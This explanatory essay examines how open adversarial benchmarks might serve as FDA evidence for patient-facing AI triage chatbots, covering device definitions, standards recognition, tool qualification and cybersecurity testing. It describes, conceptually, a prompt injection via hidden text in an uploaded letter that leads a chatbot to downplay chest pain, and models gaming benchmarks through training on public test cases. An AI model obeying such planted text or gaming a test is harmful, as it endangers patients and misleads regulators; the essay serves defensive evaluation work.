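# Open Adversarial Benchmarks as Regulatory Evidence for Clinical AI Safety

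## What device regulators need to know and what an adversarial benchmark measures

An adversarial benchmark is a reusable set of attacks or misleading inputs, with scoring rules, that measures how an AI system fails under hostile conditions. Computer scientists developed such benchmarks to compare models and test defenses. Medical device regulators decide whether a company may sell a particular product for a particular use. Adversarial benchmarks are now relevant to that decision because AI software gives diagnoses and medical advice, and software that misreads a deliberately altered file can hurt a patient. Whether a public benchmark could supply part of a regulator's evidence depends on what the regulator has to decide and what the benchmark's score means.

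The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Before selling a device, a manufacturer usually sends the FDA a premarket submission meant to show that the device may go on sale.

### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended purpose. The statutory definition, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, covers any instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify without hardware of its own. The FDA looks at the maker's objective intent, which it may infer from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer of medical use does not necessarily exclude a product from the definition.

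In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists the exclusions: administrative software for health facilities, wellness software with no link to disease, electronic medical records, certain software that only transfers, stores or displays device data, and certain kinds of clinical decision support. Much medical software built on language models is close to the boundary of that last category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws that boundary, but it is a guidance document, so it records current thinking and is not binding. To be excluded from the device definition, a program must meet four conditions: it must not analyze medical images or signals; it must work from ordinary medical information; it must offer recommendations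 to a health professional; and it must let that professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying on the recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to check. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails the third and is a device.

This section uses an invented triage chatbot as an example. A patient describes symptoms in ordinary language and can upload documents such as a discharge letter, a lab report or a photographed medication list. The chatbot reads everything and replies with one of four levels of advice: call an ambulance, see a clinician today, book an appointment in the next few days, or manage at home. No clinician sees the advice before the patient does. The manufacturer licenses a general-purpose language model from an AI company and adds its own instructions, reference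 material and filters.

Under the FDA's interpretation, the chatbot is a device because it gives recommendations to patients. The agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software that meets the definition, such as certain tools that generate health reminders, but it is unlikely to make that choice for the chatbot. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA discussion paper for an advisory committee, lists patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations to patients among the functions on which the agency focuses its oversight, though the paper disclaims any change of policy.

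The same paper distinguishes the licensed model from the product. A general-purpose model typically has no medical intended use and so is generally not a device, but a chatbot that a manufacturer builds on it can be. Most benchmarks report scores for bare models, which are only one component of such a product. The manufacturer's instructions and filters might make the finished chatbot harder to mislead, and the ability to read uploads might make it easier. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) recommends that manufacturers run most tests on the final finished device and justify any difference between it and the tested version that could affect performance.

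### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, go on sale without premarket review. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. Most Class III devices need premarket approval. Novel devices of low to moderate risk can take another route, called De Novo.

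In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer must show that its new device has "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, as the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data can include clinical results, bench tests and software validation.

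The relative standard is awkward to apply to adversarial testing, because if nobody has attacked the predicate, there are no results to compare with the new device's. The technology clause may matter more. Suppose the nearest predicate for the triage chatbot were an older symptom checker built from fixed multiple-choice questions, where an attacker has no way to insert a hidden instruction. A reviewer could reasonably decide that the chatbot's free text and uploaded documents raise a different question of safety, and the chatbot could not then use the 510(k) route.

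A device with no suitable predicate usually goes through De Novo review, where the manufacturer must justify it on its own evidence rather than by comparison with an existing device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* requires evidence that "general controls" (the baseline rules for all devices), alone or with "special controls" (extra requirements for one type of device), give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. The agency can decline a request if the performance data are insufficient to judge this. If it grants one, it creates a new device type, publishes any special controls for that type, and lets later manufacturers use the device as a predicate. In the first De Novo grant for a patient-facing chatbot, the FDA could therefore include adversarial testing in the special controls, and later products of the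 same type would have to meet the same requirement.

Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to devices that support or sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential, unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the FDA approves a device only if the application contains enough "valid scientific evidence" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The application normally has a section for laboratory studies and another for clinical investigations, which covers protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and patient complaints. A benchmark result could only belong among the laboratory studies because it involves no patients.

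In its 2024 discussion paper, the FDA named De Novo and premarket approval as the routes for new intended uses. De Novo looks more likely for the chatbot, though a finding that bad triage advice poses an unreasonable risk of injury would put the product in Class III. The FDA also said that care delivered directly to patients, with little or no professional oversight, would need new types of evidence.

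### Method, criterion and judgment

AI papers often present a benchmark score as if it were a safety finding. Device reviewers separate that claim into a measurement, a threshold and a decision, and different people may be responsible for each.

A test method is a written procedure for producing a measurement. To test the chatbot, an evaluator might take 400 patient cases for which a panel of clinicians has agreed on the right level of urgency, attach a document with misleading content to each, run the chatbot, and calculate the percentage of cases in which its advice is less urgent than the panel's. Even an excellent procedure does not establish whether a result of, say, 3% is good or bad.

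An acceptance criterion is the result, fixed before testing, that a device must reach to pass. If the criterion were "no more than 2% of cases", the chatbot at 3% would fail. The criterion must be fixed in advance because a manufacturer that has already seen the 3% result can usually find reasons to set the limit at 4%. A leaderboard ranks systems without an acceptance criterion, so the best of twenty chatbots may still be unfit to give advice.

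Regulators decide whether a device is safe and effective, and they consider much more than one test. For Class III devices, the FDA considers who will use the device, the conditions of use, the probable benefit weighed against probable injury, and the device's reliability. A 2% failure rate under attack could be tolerable in a product that few people have reason to attack and that sends many patients to hospital in time, but intolerable if the failures mostly affected patients with chest pain.

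Manufacturers of physical devices already report their tests along these lines. The FDA's *Recommended Content and Format of Non-Clinical Bench Performance Testing Information* (2019) covers tests of properties such as fatigue, wear and burst pressure. It leaves software verification and validation to other guidance, so it does not govern AI benchmarks, but its test report template separates results from their interpretation. The manufacturer describes the method, states any pass/fail criteria and gives the results, then discusses what the results imply and why the criteria make clinical, scientific or engineering sense. The template also allows tests that only characterize a device and have no pass mark. For example, a manufacturer can report an inspection of a coating for voids and cracks this way if it explains how it assessed what it saw. Most adversarial benchmarks today would fit best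 as characterization tests.

Someone still has to set the threshold, and its source affects the paperwork. One possible source is a recognized consensus standard, which comes from a voluntary standards body and which the FDA has listed as usable to meet part of a device requirement. A manufacturer that follows such a standard in full can submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the standard. Under the bench-testing guidance, manufacturers generally don't have to justify a criterion they took directly from a recognized standard or an FDA guidance document. According to the Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, the FDA usually does not ask for the complete test report with a declaration if the standard defines both a method and acceptance criteria, but the manufacturer adds a summary if the standard defines only a method. A benchmark with a method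 but no criterion would therefore leave each manufacturer to propose and defend its own threshold.

Even a full set of declarations does not determine the FDA's decision. The FDA warned in its 2018 guidance that conformity with standards generally satisfies only part of a submission, because a device may raise safety questions that no recognized standard addresses. It also said that it evaluates each submission as a whole.

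### What an attack measures

An adversarial benchmark contains many cases like the following two, with a rule for deciding which outcomes count as failures. In the first, a program correctly labels a skin lesion in a photograph as malignant. An attacker then changes the image file too slightly for a dermatologist to notice, and the program labels the lesion benign. In the second, a patient uploads a referral letter to a triage chatbot. Someone has placed text in the letter that the software reads but the patient does not see, instructing the chatbot to treat the symptoms as minor. The patient describes crushing chest pain, and the chatbot recommends an appointment next week.

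The examples differ in what the attacker needs. Someone altering the image must reach the file between the camera and the classifier, which might take an insider or a breached hospital network, but someone planting the text only needs to write a document that a patient will later upload. A threat model states who the attacker is, what access they have, how much effort they can make, and what harm they seek. Without one, an attack result is hard to use. A chatbot that withstands a careless prankster may fail against a patient who wants to be seen sooner and has hours to try different wordings. That patient wants advice that is too urgent, an error that a count of insufficiently urgent advice would miss.

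The usual summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the defined failure. The result depends on how the evaluator treats cases that the chatbot fails even without an attack. Suppose the chatbot under-triages 6 of 100 cases when the documents are clean, and 10 of the same 100, including the original 6, when the documents carry hidden text. An evaluator could report a 10% failure rate under attack, a rise of 4 percentage points, or a success rate of 4.3%, since the attack spoiled 4 of the 94 cases the chatbot had handled correctly. All three figures are correct, and a manufacturer and a critic would probably choose different ones.

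The number of tries matters more. The FDA's 2024 discussion paper notes that products built on generative AI may give variable outputs for the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 2%, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a 2% attack success rate is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on how many attempts the threat model allows. Benchmark items are also usually fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would use an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted to defeat the system under test.

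Hostile inputs, unlike natural variation, have no stable base rate. Natural variation includes the blurred photographs, scans from unfamiliar machines, misspelled drug names and letters with a page missing that clinics produce without intending to mislead anyone. An evaluator can estimate how often these occur by sampling real records, so the failure rate on a representative sample roughly predicts the failure rate in use. For attacks, the frequency can change quickly. If hidden text works 30% of the time and appears in 1 of every 10,000 uploads, it spoils 3 sessions in 100,000. But the 1 in 10,000 depends on whether attackers find the trick worthwhile, and it could jump within days of somebody publishing a method that works.

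The idea of a worst case has long been part of device testing. The FDA asks manufacturers reporting bench tests to explain how their samples represented clinically relevant worst-case scenarios, such as an unfavorable size or configuration. These are the worst conditions that anatomy and ordinary use can produce, and an adversary searches for conditions worse than these.

Some inputs fall between ordinary use and deliberate attack. A genuine discharge letter might say that no follow-up is necessary, meaning for a healed fracture, and the chatbot might apply the sentence to today's chest pain. The failure looks much like one caused by hidden text, even though nobody attacked the system. A benchmark can reasonably include items with and without an attack, but it should score them separately, because a single average estimates neither the everyday failure rate nor the resistance to attack.

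### What "open" can mean

When people call a standard or benchmark "open", they may mean that the process that produced it was open, that its text is available, or that its test items are available.

Openness of process concerns who can take part. The FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* says voluntary consensus standards come from bodies that must show transparency, openness to interested parties, balanced representation and due process. A manufacturer, a hospital or a patient group can join the drafting and object to a clause.

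The principles of consensus govern how members write and approve a standard, but include no rule on what readers pay for it, so the standards body can sell the finished document. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, sells copies of ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, and the sales help to pay for its committees. A standard can therefore be developed openly and still cost money to read. In academia, by contrast, it is common for a university group to develop a benchmark without consulting anyone outside its own laboratory, then post the paper, data and scoring code for anyone to download.

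An open benchmark, in the sense used for AI systems, is one whose test items and scoring code anyone can obtain. This lets outsiders repeat a manufacturer's test, find mislabeled cases, and argue about whether the attacks resemble anything that happens in a clinic. It also lets a developer train on the test, which isn't possible merely because a standard is drafted openly or free to read. For example, a standard might require every manufacturer to test with 400 misleading documents of certain kinds. Developers could learn from this what to prepare for. But if the 400 documents and their correct answers are also public, a developer can adjust the chatbot until it handles those documents and perhaps no others.

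Physical devices mostly don't have this problem. A stent maker that knows the exact load in a fatigue test can do little except build a stent that bears it. But a language model can learn the right response to a particular document without getting any better at resisting others.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can happen by accident when a company collects text from the public internet. The FDA observed in 2024 that generative models are often trained on datasets so large that their developers cannot know everything in them, and that device manufacturers may struggle to get details of the training data behind a model they license. The maker of the triage chatbot could run an open benchmark in good faith, get an excellent score, and have no way to find out whether the model had been trained on the answers.

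## How the FDA recognizes standards and qualifies test tools

Suppose a university group publishes the benchmark described earlier, 400 patient cases with a misleading document attached to each, and wants makers of triage chatbots to use it in their premarket submissions. The group could ask the FDA to recognize the benchmark as a consensus standard, or to qualify it as a test tool under a separate program with different entry rules. If the group does neither, a manufacturer can still submit results from the benchmark, but has to justify the test itself as well as its own score.

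### Recognition under section 514(c)

In 1997, Congress gave the FDA the power to recognize outside standards under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The provision, listed under *Performance standards* in the U.S. Code, covers standards from a "nationally or internationally recognized" standards organization. Once the FDA recognizes a standard, a manufacturer can declare conformity with it to meet a requirement of device law. In 2016, Congress added that any person may request recognition, so the university group, a hospital, or a patient could file a request.

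The FDA asks for little paperwork in a recognition request. *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) lists the requester's name and address, the standard's title, any reference number and date, the product types to which declarations should routinely apply, the basis for recognition, and a brief description of what a declaration would cover. A benchmark's developers would probably find the product types and the coverage hardest to supply, because many AI benchmarks claim to measure something as broad as medical safety and name no product. A description such as "resistance to misleading documents in patient-facing triage software" would be specific enough for a reviewer to use.

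The FDA has 60 calendar days from receiving a request to recognize all, part or none of the standard. It must send the requester its reasons in writing and make them public. That is little time to assess the science behind an unfamiliar test, which may be one reason the agency relies so much on the process that produced the standard. FDA staff also sit on many standards committees, so they often know a standard well by the time someone requests recognition.

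When the FDA recognizes only part of a standard, it can exclude individual words. In May 2026 it recognized part of the new edition of ISO 10993-1, which concerns the biological safety of devices that touch patients. It left out three words in one clause and all of another clause, on estimating biological risk, according to *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard*, a summary by the consultancy Freyr. The agency could treat a benchmark the same way, for instance by recognizing the test cases and scoring rules but leaving out a pass mark it considered too lenient.

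For each standard it recognizes, the FDA normally publishes a supplementary information sheet with the standard's scope, the recognized parts, the agency's reasons and any transition dates. The sheet for a product-specific standard usually also lists relevant device types. The FDA later formally recognizes the standard in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It published recent notices in June 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. Manufacturers don't have to wait for the notice, because the FDA accepts declarations as soon as a standard enters its online database.

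When a standards body revises a recognized standard, the FDA decides separately whether to recognize the new version. If it does, it may accept declarations of conformity to either version during a transition period. The agency sets the length of that period by weighing the harm from delaying a scientific update against how hard the change is for manufacturers, and it can allow no transition if the change concerns an emerging public health problem. Devices already on sale keep their clearance or approval, and a cleared device can still serve as a predicate, but a new product can't rely on a declaration of conformity to the withdrawn version.

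The FDA may also withdraw recognition without a replacement if a standard is no longer appropriate for meeting a device requirement. Many entries leave the database. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, counted 1,671 standards there on September 20, 2024 and 1,552 on October 10.

The FDA could in principle use this process to withdraw recognition of a benchmark that had stopped working, but the process suits standards that become outdated over years. If a widely used language model were trained on the 400 cases, manufacturers could keep declaring conformity to the benchmark until somebody noticed, persuaded the agency and waited for a Federal Register notice. The recognition procedure includes no routine check for this contamination, because there was no reason to include one when the listed standards covered products such as needles and hip joints.

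### Where the standard has to come from

A request for the FDA to recognize the 400-case benchmark as a standard would face an obstacle before anyone at the agency looked at the cases. The FDA considers standards from bodies whose process has five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. These attributes come from Circular A-119, a White House Office of Management and Budget policy on how federal agencies use private standards.

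Openness concerns who can take part in the drafting, so a public download doesn't satisfy it. If the university group takes corrections through a public code repository, it gets closer, but it alone still decides which ones to accept. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body for medical devices, lets the public attend all meetings of the groups that approve its standards, under its *Consensus body policies and operations*.

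Balance requires meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating. A benchmark written by one laboratory does not meet this requirement, even if the researchers have nothing to sell. A company's benchmark fails it more seriously, especially if the company also develops one of the models it ranks. AAMI usually appoints two chairs, one from industry and one from users, regulators or other interests, according to its *Consensus body membership and structure*.

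Peer review serves some of the same purpose as due process but doesn't meet the FDA's expectations, which are public written procedures, adequate notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other participants' objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts. A manufacturer that thinks a benchmark case has the wrong answer gets none of this from a journal, and has nowhere to appeal if the authors ignore its email. At AAMI, a properly filed appeal suspends the disputed action until AAMI can consider or resolve the appeal.

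Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, among parties with different interests after fair consideration of objections. Agreement among twelve coauthors is therefore not enough. For a full standard, AAMI holds a formal ballot and a public review, as described in its *Development of standards and TIRs*.

So neither the university group nor a company could get its benchmark recognized by acting alone, but either could take it to an established body. Besides ISO and its peers, the FDA will consider standards from professional societies and industry associations that meet the criteria. The FDA's database also shows complete recognition for version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a free method for rating the severity of software flaws. FIRST, an association of computer security response teams, publishes CVSS.

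One drawback of the move is that manufacturers whose products might fail the benchmark would sit on the committee and vote on its contents. Balance rules stop them from controlling the result, but they would have an incentive to argue for easier cases. Sometimes they would be right, since they know more than academics about what patients upload.

### Grounds for refusal

The FDA could still refuse a benchmark from a suitable body because of its content. It generally refuses standards whose methods are not scientifically acceptable or technically feasible, or conflict with other recognized standards, published policy, regulation or statute. It may also refuse a standard that creates a barrier to trade or impedes innovation.

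The main dispute would be over scientific acceptability, because it covers mislabeled cases, unstable scores and attacks that don't resemble anything in a clinic. Feasibility is a problem for some adversarial tests because they require access to a model's internal parameters, which a chatbot maker doesn't have if it licenses the model through an online service. The benchmark could conflict with existing standards if it counted every failure equally, since manufacturers following ISO 14971, the risk management standard, consider how severe each harm would be.

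The last two grounds are discretionary, and a carelessly designed benchmark could trigger either. A benchmark that runs only on its sponsor's paid cloud service might look like a trade barrier. One that counts any refusal to read a document as a success would favor chatbots that refuse everything and penalize companies trying to build chatbots that read documents safely.

Refusal to recognize a standard means that the FDA sees little use for it in meeting a legal requirement. Manufacturers can't sign a declaration of conformity to that standard, but the refusal does not ban the test.

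### What a declaration of conformity settles

If the benchmark passes all of this and the FDA recognizes it in full, a manufacturer could run the 400 cases in-house and sign a declaration of conformity. By law the FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data fail to demonstrate conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. A false declaration is a prohibited act. The agency can ask for the supporting data at any time, and the manufacturer must keep them for two years after classification or approval or for the device's expected design life, whichever is longer.

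The declaration must cover the recognized version without deviating from its requirements. If the manufacturer dropped 20 cases because they mentioned medicines that Americans can't buy, it could no longer declare conformity, even if the change made sense. The manufacturer must also finish testing before it files. The FDA accepts a promise of future conformity only in limited cases, and never alongside a declaration.

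A declaration of conformity proves less when the standard has no acceptance criterion. Suppose one chatbot gives insufficiently urgent advice in 3% of the cases and another in 30%. If the standard requires only that manufacturers run the test correctly and report the result, both manufacturers can truthfully declare conformity. The difference would appear only in the criteria and summary of results that each submits with its declaration. If a standard has neither a method nor criteria, the FDA expects a complete test report.

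This leaves most of the hard questions with the reviewer. The manufacturer of the first chatbot might propose a limit of 5% and cite the rate at which nurses under-triage similar patients. The reviewer would have to decide whether nurses are the right comparison, check whether the 12 failures included heart attacks, and judge whether one run per case was enough for a product that answers differently each time. The next month, a second reviewer handling a different chatbot might accept a limit of 2% and reject 5%. Recognition would help by giving both reviewers a common measurement, but they would still have no common threshold for acceptance.

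The FDA already handles hardware standards that describe test methods but do not give specific acceptance criteria for every necessary test. It cites IEC 60601-1-2, on electromagnetic disturbances, as an example. In other fields, a general standard has companion documents with criteria for particular devices, as in the ISO 80369 series for small connectors on medical tubing. A standards body could do the same for adversarial testing, with one general document on how to attack a system and score the result, and short companions that set limits for triage chatbots or for software that reads skin photographs. Agreeing on the companions would take longer, because setting each limit requires deciding how many errors patients should tolerate.

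A manufacturer can also use a method without any declaration. The FDA allows "general use" of a consensus standard that it has not recognized, or of a recognized one that the manufacturer has modified, and recommends including the reason for the choice and the underlying data. Section 514(c) also lets manufacturers use other data or information to meet any device requirement. A company could therefore submit results from the university group's benchmark today, but each company that did so would have to explain separately why the cases are suitable, how it ruled out contamination and what score is good enough.

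### The case of AAMI CR515

The recognized document closest to this subject is probably AAMI CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices*. AAMI published the 26-page report in June 2025 and sells it for US$189. It covers threats that arise when companies collect training data or design, deploy, use or maintain devices that contain machine learning. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report leaves out ordinary software security problems and supplements SW96, AAMI's standard on managing security risk.

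The FDA entered CR515 in its database with complete recognition on December 22, 2025, and announced it in Recognition List 065 on February 19, 2026. List 066, in August 2026, did not change the entry.

CR stands for consensus report, a format AAMI introduced in 2019 for urgent or narrow topics. TechNation reported at the time of the first one that a consensus report draws on the knowledge of a select group of stakeholders and does not go through the same formal process as a standard. AAMI (2026) said its committee chose the format for CR515 because AI security threats were emerging too quickly for a full standard.

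The FDA's full recognition of such a document is a little surprising, given what the agency asks about openness and balance. It may have judged the shorter process sufficient, or relied on AAMI's standing. Either way, this is encouraging for anyone who wants the FDA to recognize a benchmark. A standards body could issue one as a consensus report much faster than as a standard, and CR515 entered the database six months after it was published.

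Eric Henry, a quality and compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed for a magazine on hospital equipment, calls CR515 a valuable list of considerations. But he argues that its faster process, with a lower bar for review and approval, leaves more room for interpretation and for mismatches with other documents. He also says CR515 does not make clear how its considerations fit into the design controls that manufacturers already follow for software. Henry would base security work on IEC 81001-5-1, an established standard for health software, and add CR515 where it applies. Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, told Arnett that AAMI had no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a fuller document but might do so later.

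More importantly for benchmarks, CR515 appears to contain no test method. AAMI and ANSI describe it as guidance on threats, and neither mentions a set of attacks, a scoring rule or a pass mark. A manufacturer could consider every threat in the report and still not know how often its chatbot follows hidden instructions. A declaration of conformity to CR515 would show a reviewer that the company had considered attacks, but the reviewer would need the company's own test reports to learn how the product performed.

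Recognition may still have changed what reviewers ask. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA security questions specific to AI after the agency issued draft guidance in January 2025 and recognized CR515. The firm gives no count and sells advice on such questions, and the draft guidance could explain much of the increase. But Henry has seen the FDA cite or copy text from supposedly optional standards in letters telling manufacturers what their submissions lack, which is consistent with recognition influencing reviewers. If reviewers treated a recognized benchmark similarly, a chatbot maker that skipped it would probably have to explain why. The security testing that the FDA requires depends instead on its premarket cybersecurity rules.

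### Qualifying a benchmark as a tool

The FDA evaluates test tools through its Medical Device Development Tools program. A developer asks the agency to qualify a tool, such as a questionnaire, a laboratory model or a measurement procedure, for a stated context of use, which defines the exact purpose, device type and conditions for which the FDA will accept the results. If the FDA agrees, any manufacturer can use the tool within that context, and reviewers should not need to examine its suitability again. According to the definition quoted in MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, qualification means that the FDA accepts the evidence that the tool yields "scientifically-plausible measurements" and works as intended.

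That rubric is the program's nearest precedent for a security benchmark. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, developed it to help people apply CVSS to medical devices. In CVSS, an analyst rates a software flaw by answering questions such as how an attacker could reach it and how much damage would follow. These questions come from general computing, and the answers are less obvious for an infusion pump than for a web server. The rubric breaks each part of the rating into structured questions, and the analyst records every answer, according to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*.

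MITRE worked with a group that included the FDA, manufacturers, hospitals, and security and safety experts. The aim from early on was to produce risk measures that companies could submit as "regulatory evidence", a phrase that RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes from a 2018 article by FDA and MITRE leaders. MITRE's submission is dated November 14, 2017. The FDA announced the qualification almost three years later, on October 20, 2020, and recognized version 3.0 of CVSS at the same time. The FDA explained in *New Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Qualification for Cybersecurity* that the two gave everyone involved in disclosing a flaw a common way to discuss its severity and urgency.

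This pairing is a useful model for adversarial benchmarks. CVSS, the recognized standard, supplies the scale, and the rubric, the qualified tool, shows how to apply it to medical devices. Similarly, a consensus standard could define attack types and reporting rules, and a qualified tool could supply cases for triage chatbots.

The rubric is weaker evidence that the FDA would qualify an attack benchmark. Analysts use it to rate known flaws, and it does not involve attacking a device. Publishing its questions does little harm, but if the university group made its 400 documents public, it would have to show that contamination had not inflated the scores. The group would also need evidence that the panel's answers were correct, that repeated runs gave similar scores, and that the cases resembled what patients upload.

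### The FDA's own tools and accredited laboratories

The FDA also publishes a catalog of regulatory science tools. These are test methods, physical models, datasets and software that its own device scientists have developed, mainly for areas that have no recognized standard or qualified tool yet. A manufacturer that uses one still has to show that it suits the product, because listing a tool doesn't give it the same acceptance as qualifying it. An outside group couldn't submit its benchmark directly to the catalog, but it could work with FDA scientists on a version for the agency to list. That would be a relatively quick way to get reviewers used to adversarial tests before anyone asked them to accept a score.

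Under the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), accreditation bodies that meet the FDA's criteria approve laboratories to test devices against certain recognized standards. Congress created the program under section 514(d) as a pilot in 2017 and made it permanent in 2022. The FDA accepts the laboratories' results unless it finds a reason not to, and it can audit the laboratories. The program's guidance covers biocompatibility and the safety of electrical equipment.

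ASCA could not admit a new benchmark, because a laboratory needs a recognized standard to test against. ASCA might become valuable later, because a manufacturer that tests its own chatbot can run the benchmark ten times and report the best run. An accredited laboratory with fixed procedures would make that harder, but it could not correct the score of a model that has already trained on the test cases.

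### The door that fits best

The tools program fits an adversarial benchmark best. A university group or company can apply directly, without a consensus body. Applicants must provide evidence that the measurement is meaningful for a particular use, which is the main doubt about AI benchmarks, whereas recognition depends heavily on how a document was developed. A tool can also be useful without an acceptance criterion. The FDA could qualify the 400 cases as a way to measure under-triage in patient-facing chatbots and decide the tolerable rate when it reviews each product.

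A narrow context of use would also prevent a common misuse of benchmark scores. For example, a company could not cite a qualification for English-language triage chatbots to support software that reads chest scans or a language model that isn't part of a product.

The program's weak point is that it may move too slowly for AI benchmarks. It was slow in its early years. When RAPS reported on the rubric, the program's second qualified tool was a 21-item questionnaire about quality of life with heart failure. A three-year review does little harm to such a questionnaire, but an AI company might release several generations of models in that time, and each could have been trained on the public cases. The FDA also qualified a specific version of the rubric, 0.12.04, so if a benchmark replaced its cases every few months, its qualification might cover only cases that should no longer be used.

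The developers could try to avoid this by asking the FDA to qualify the procedure for writing, checking and scoring cases, and to treat each new batch as an output of that procedure. The MITRE rubric is not a precedent for this approach, and the developers would have to show that successive batches were equally difficult. Without such evidence, a chatbot that failed 5% of last year's cases and 3% of this year's might have improved or might just have been given easier cases.

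## What premarket cybersecurity rules ask manufacturers to test

The maker of a triage chatbot must already send the FDA security evidence, whether or not the agency ever recognizes or qualifies an adversarial benchmark. The law requires some of this evidence, but most of the detail, including everything about testing, comes from guidance.

### Section 524B

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B, on "cyber devices", to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, effective March 29, 2023. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) reports that the FDA was due to add the section to its "refuse to accept" checklist that October, so that it could turn away submissions that lacked the required security information before reviewing them in depth.

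The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorized, that can connect to the internet, and that has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The triage chatbot plainly meets this definition. Under the FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device meets the internet requirement if it can connect by any means, intentionally or not, so a USB port that only a service engineer uses is enough.

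The manufacturer of a cyber device has four duties. It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and issue patches on a regular cycle and urgently for critical flaws. It must provide a software bill of materials, an inventory of the product's software components. Finally, it must meet any other requirements the FDA sets by regulation.

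None of these duties specifies a test. The FDA could use the last one to require adversarial testing, but only by issuing a regulation, and the agency says in guidance that it is not obliged to issue one. For now, the statute requires documents, processes and patches, and the FDA recommends particular tests only in guidance.

The FDA replaced the September 2023 version of that guidance in June 2025 and issued the current version on February 3, 2026. The agency made the latest revision under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the revision replaces references to the FDA's old quality system rule with references to the new one, which builds on the international standard ISO 13485. A test plan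 that followed the June 2025 version should therefore need little revision.

Although the recommendations are not binding, weak security evidence can keep a product off the market, because the FDA treats security as part of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently identified threat. The agency might ask for more performance data, and if the data were inadequate, it would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate. This partly resolves the earlier concern about 510(k) comparisons, because the FDA also considers newer threats, so a chatbot maker can't rely on nobody having attacked the predicate.

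### The recommended tests

The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider four kinds of security testing for their submissions. The first covers security requirements. The manufacturer shows that it implemented each security feature in the design and explains where it drew the boundary of the system. For the triage chatbot, it would have to decide whether that boundary includes the licensed language model, which may run on the AI company's servers.

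Threat mitigation testing requires the manufacturer to show that its controls work against the threats in its threat model, including attacks that could harm many patients at once. Suppose the threat model includes hidden text in uploaded letters, and the control is a filter that removes it. The manufacturer could run the 400 benchmark cases with the filter off and then on, and report both failure rates. Threat mitigation testing is probably the most natural place for an adversarial benchmark in a submission today. But if the manufacturer never thought of hidden text, this testing won't reveal the omission.

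In vulnerability testing, manufacturers scan for known flaws, look for default or easily guessed passwords, examine the code, and check whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses. They also test abuse cases and malformed or unexpected inputs. One method is fuzz testing, in which a tester feeds the software damaged or unexpected data to see whether it fails. Fuzzing might reveal that a corrupted PDF crashes the chatbot's document reader. It would probably miss an instruction hidden in the letter, because the letter is a valid file and doesn't crash the chatbot. The chatbot replies fluently with bad advice, and the tester needs a clinically correct answer to recognize the error. The 400 cases could supply those answers if the manufacturer submitted them as abuse cases.

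In penetration testing, testers try to find and exploit vulnerabilities in the product. The FDA asks for a report on the testers' independence and technical expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the work, and the results, findings and observations. The manufacturer should state whether the testers were internal or external and how independent they were of the product's designers. An outside firm may sometimes be needed for adequate independence, and the manufacturer should then submit the firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out embarrassing findings.

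The manufacturer also adds its own assessment of the findings, including its reasons for leaving any problem unfixed. If it postpones a fix, it gives a timeline and says whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update. The FDA recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year.

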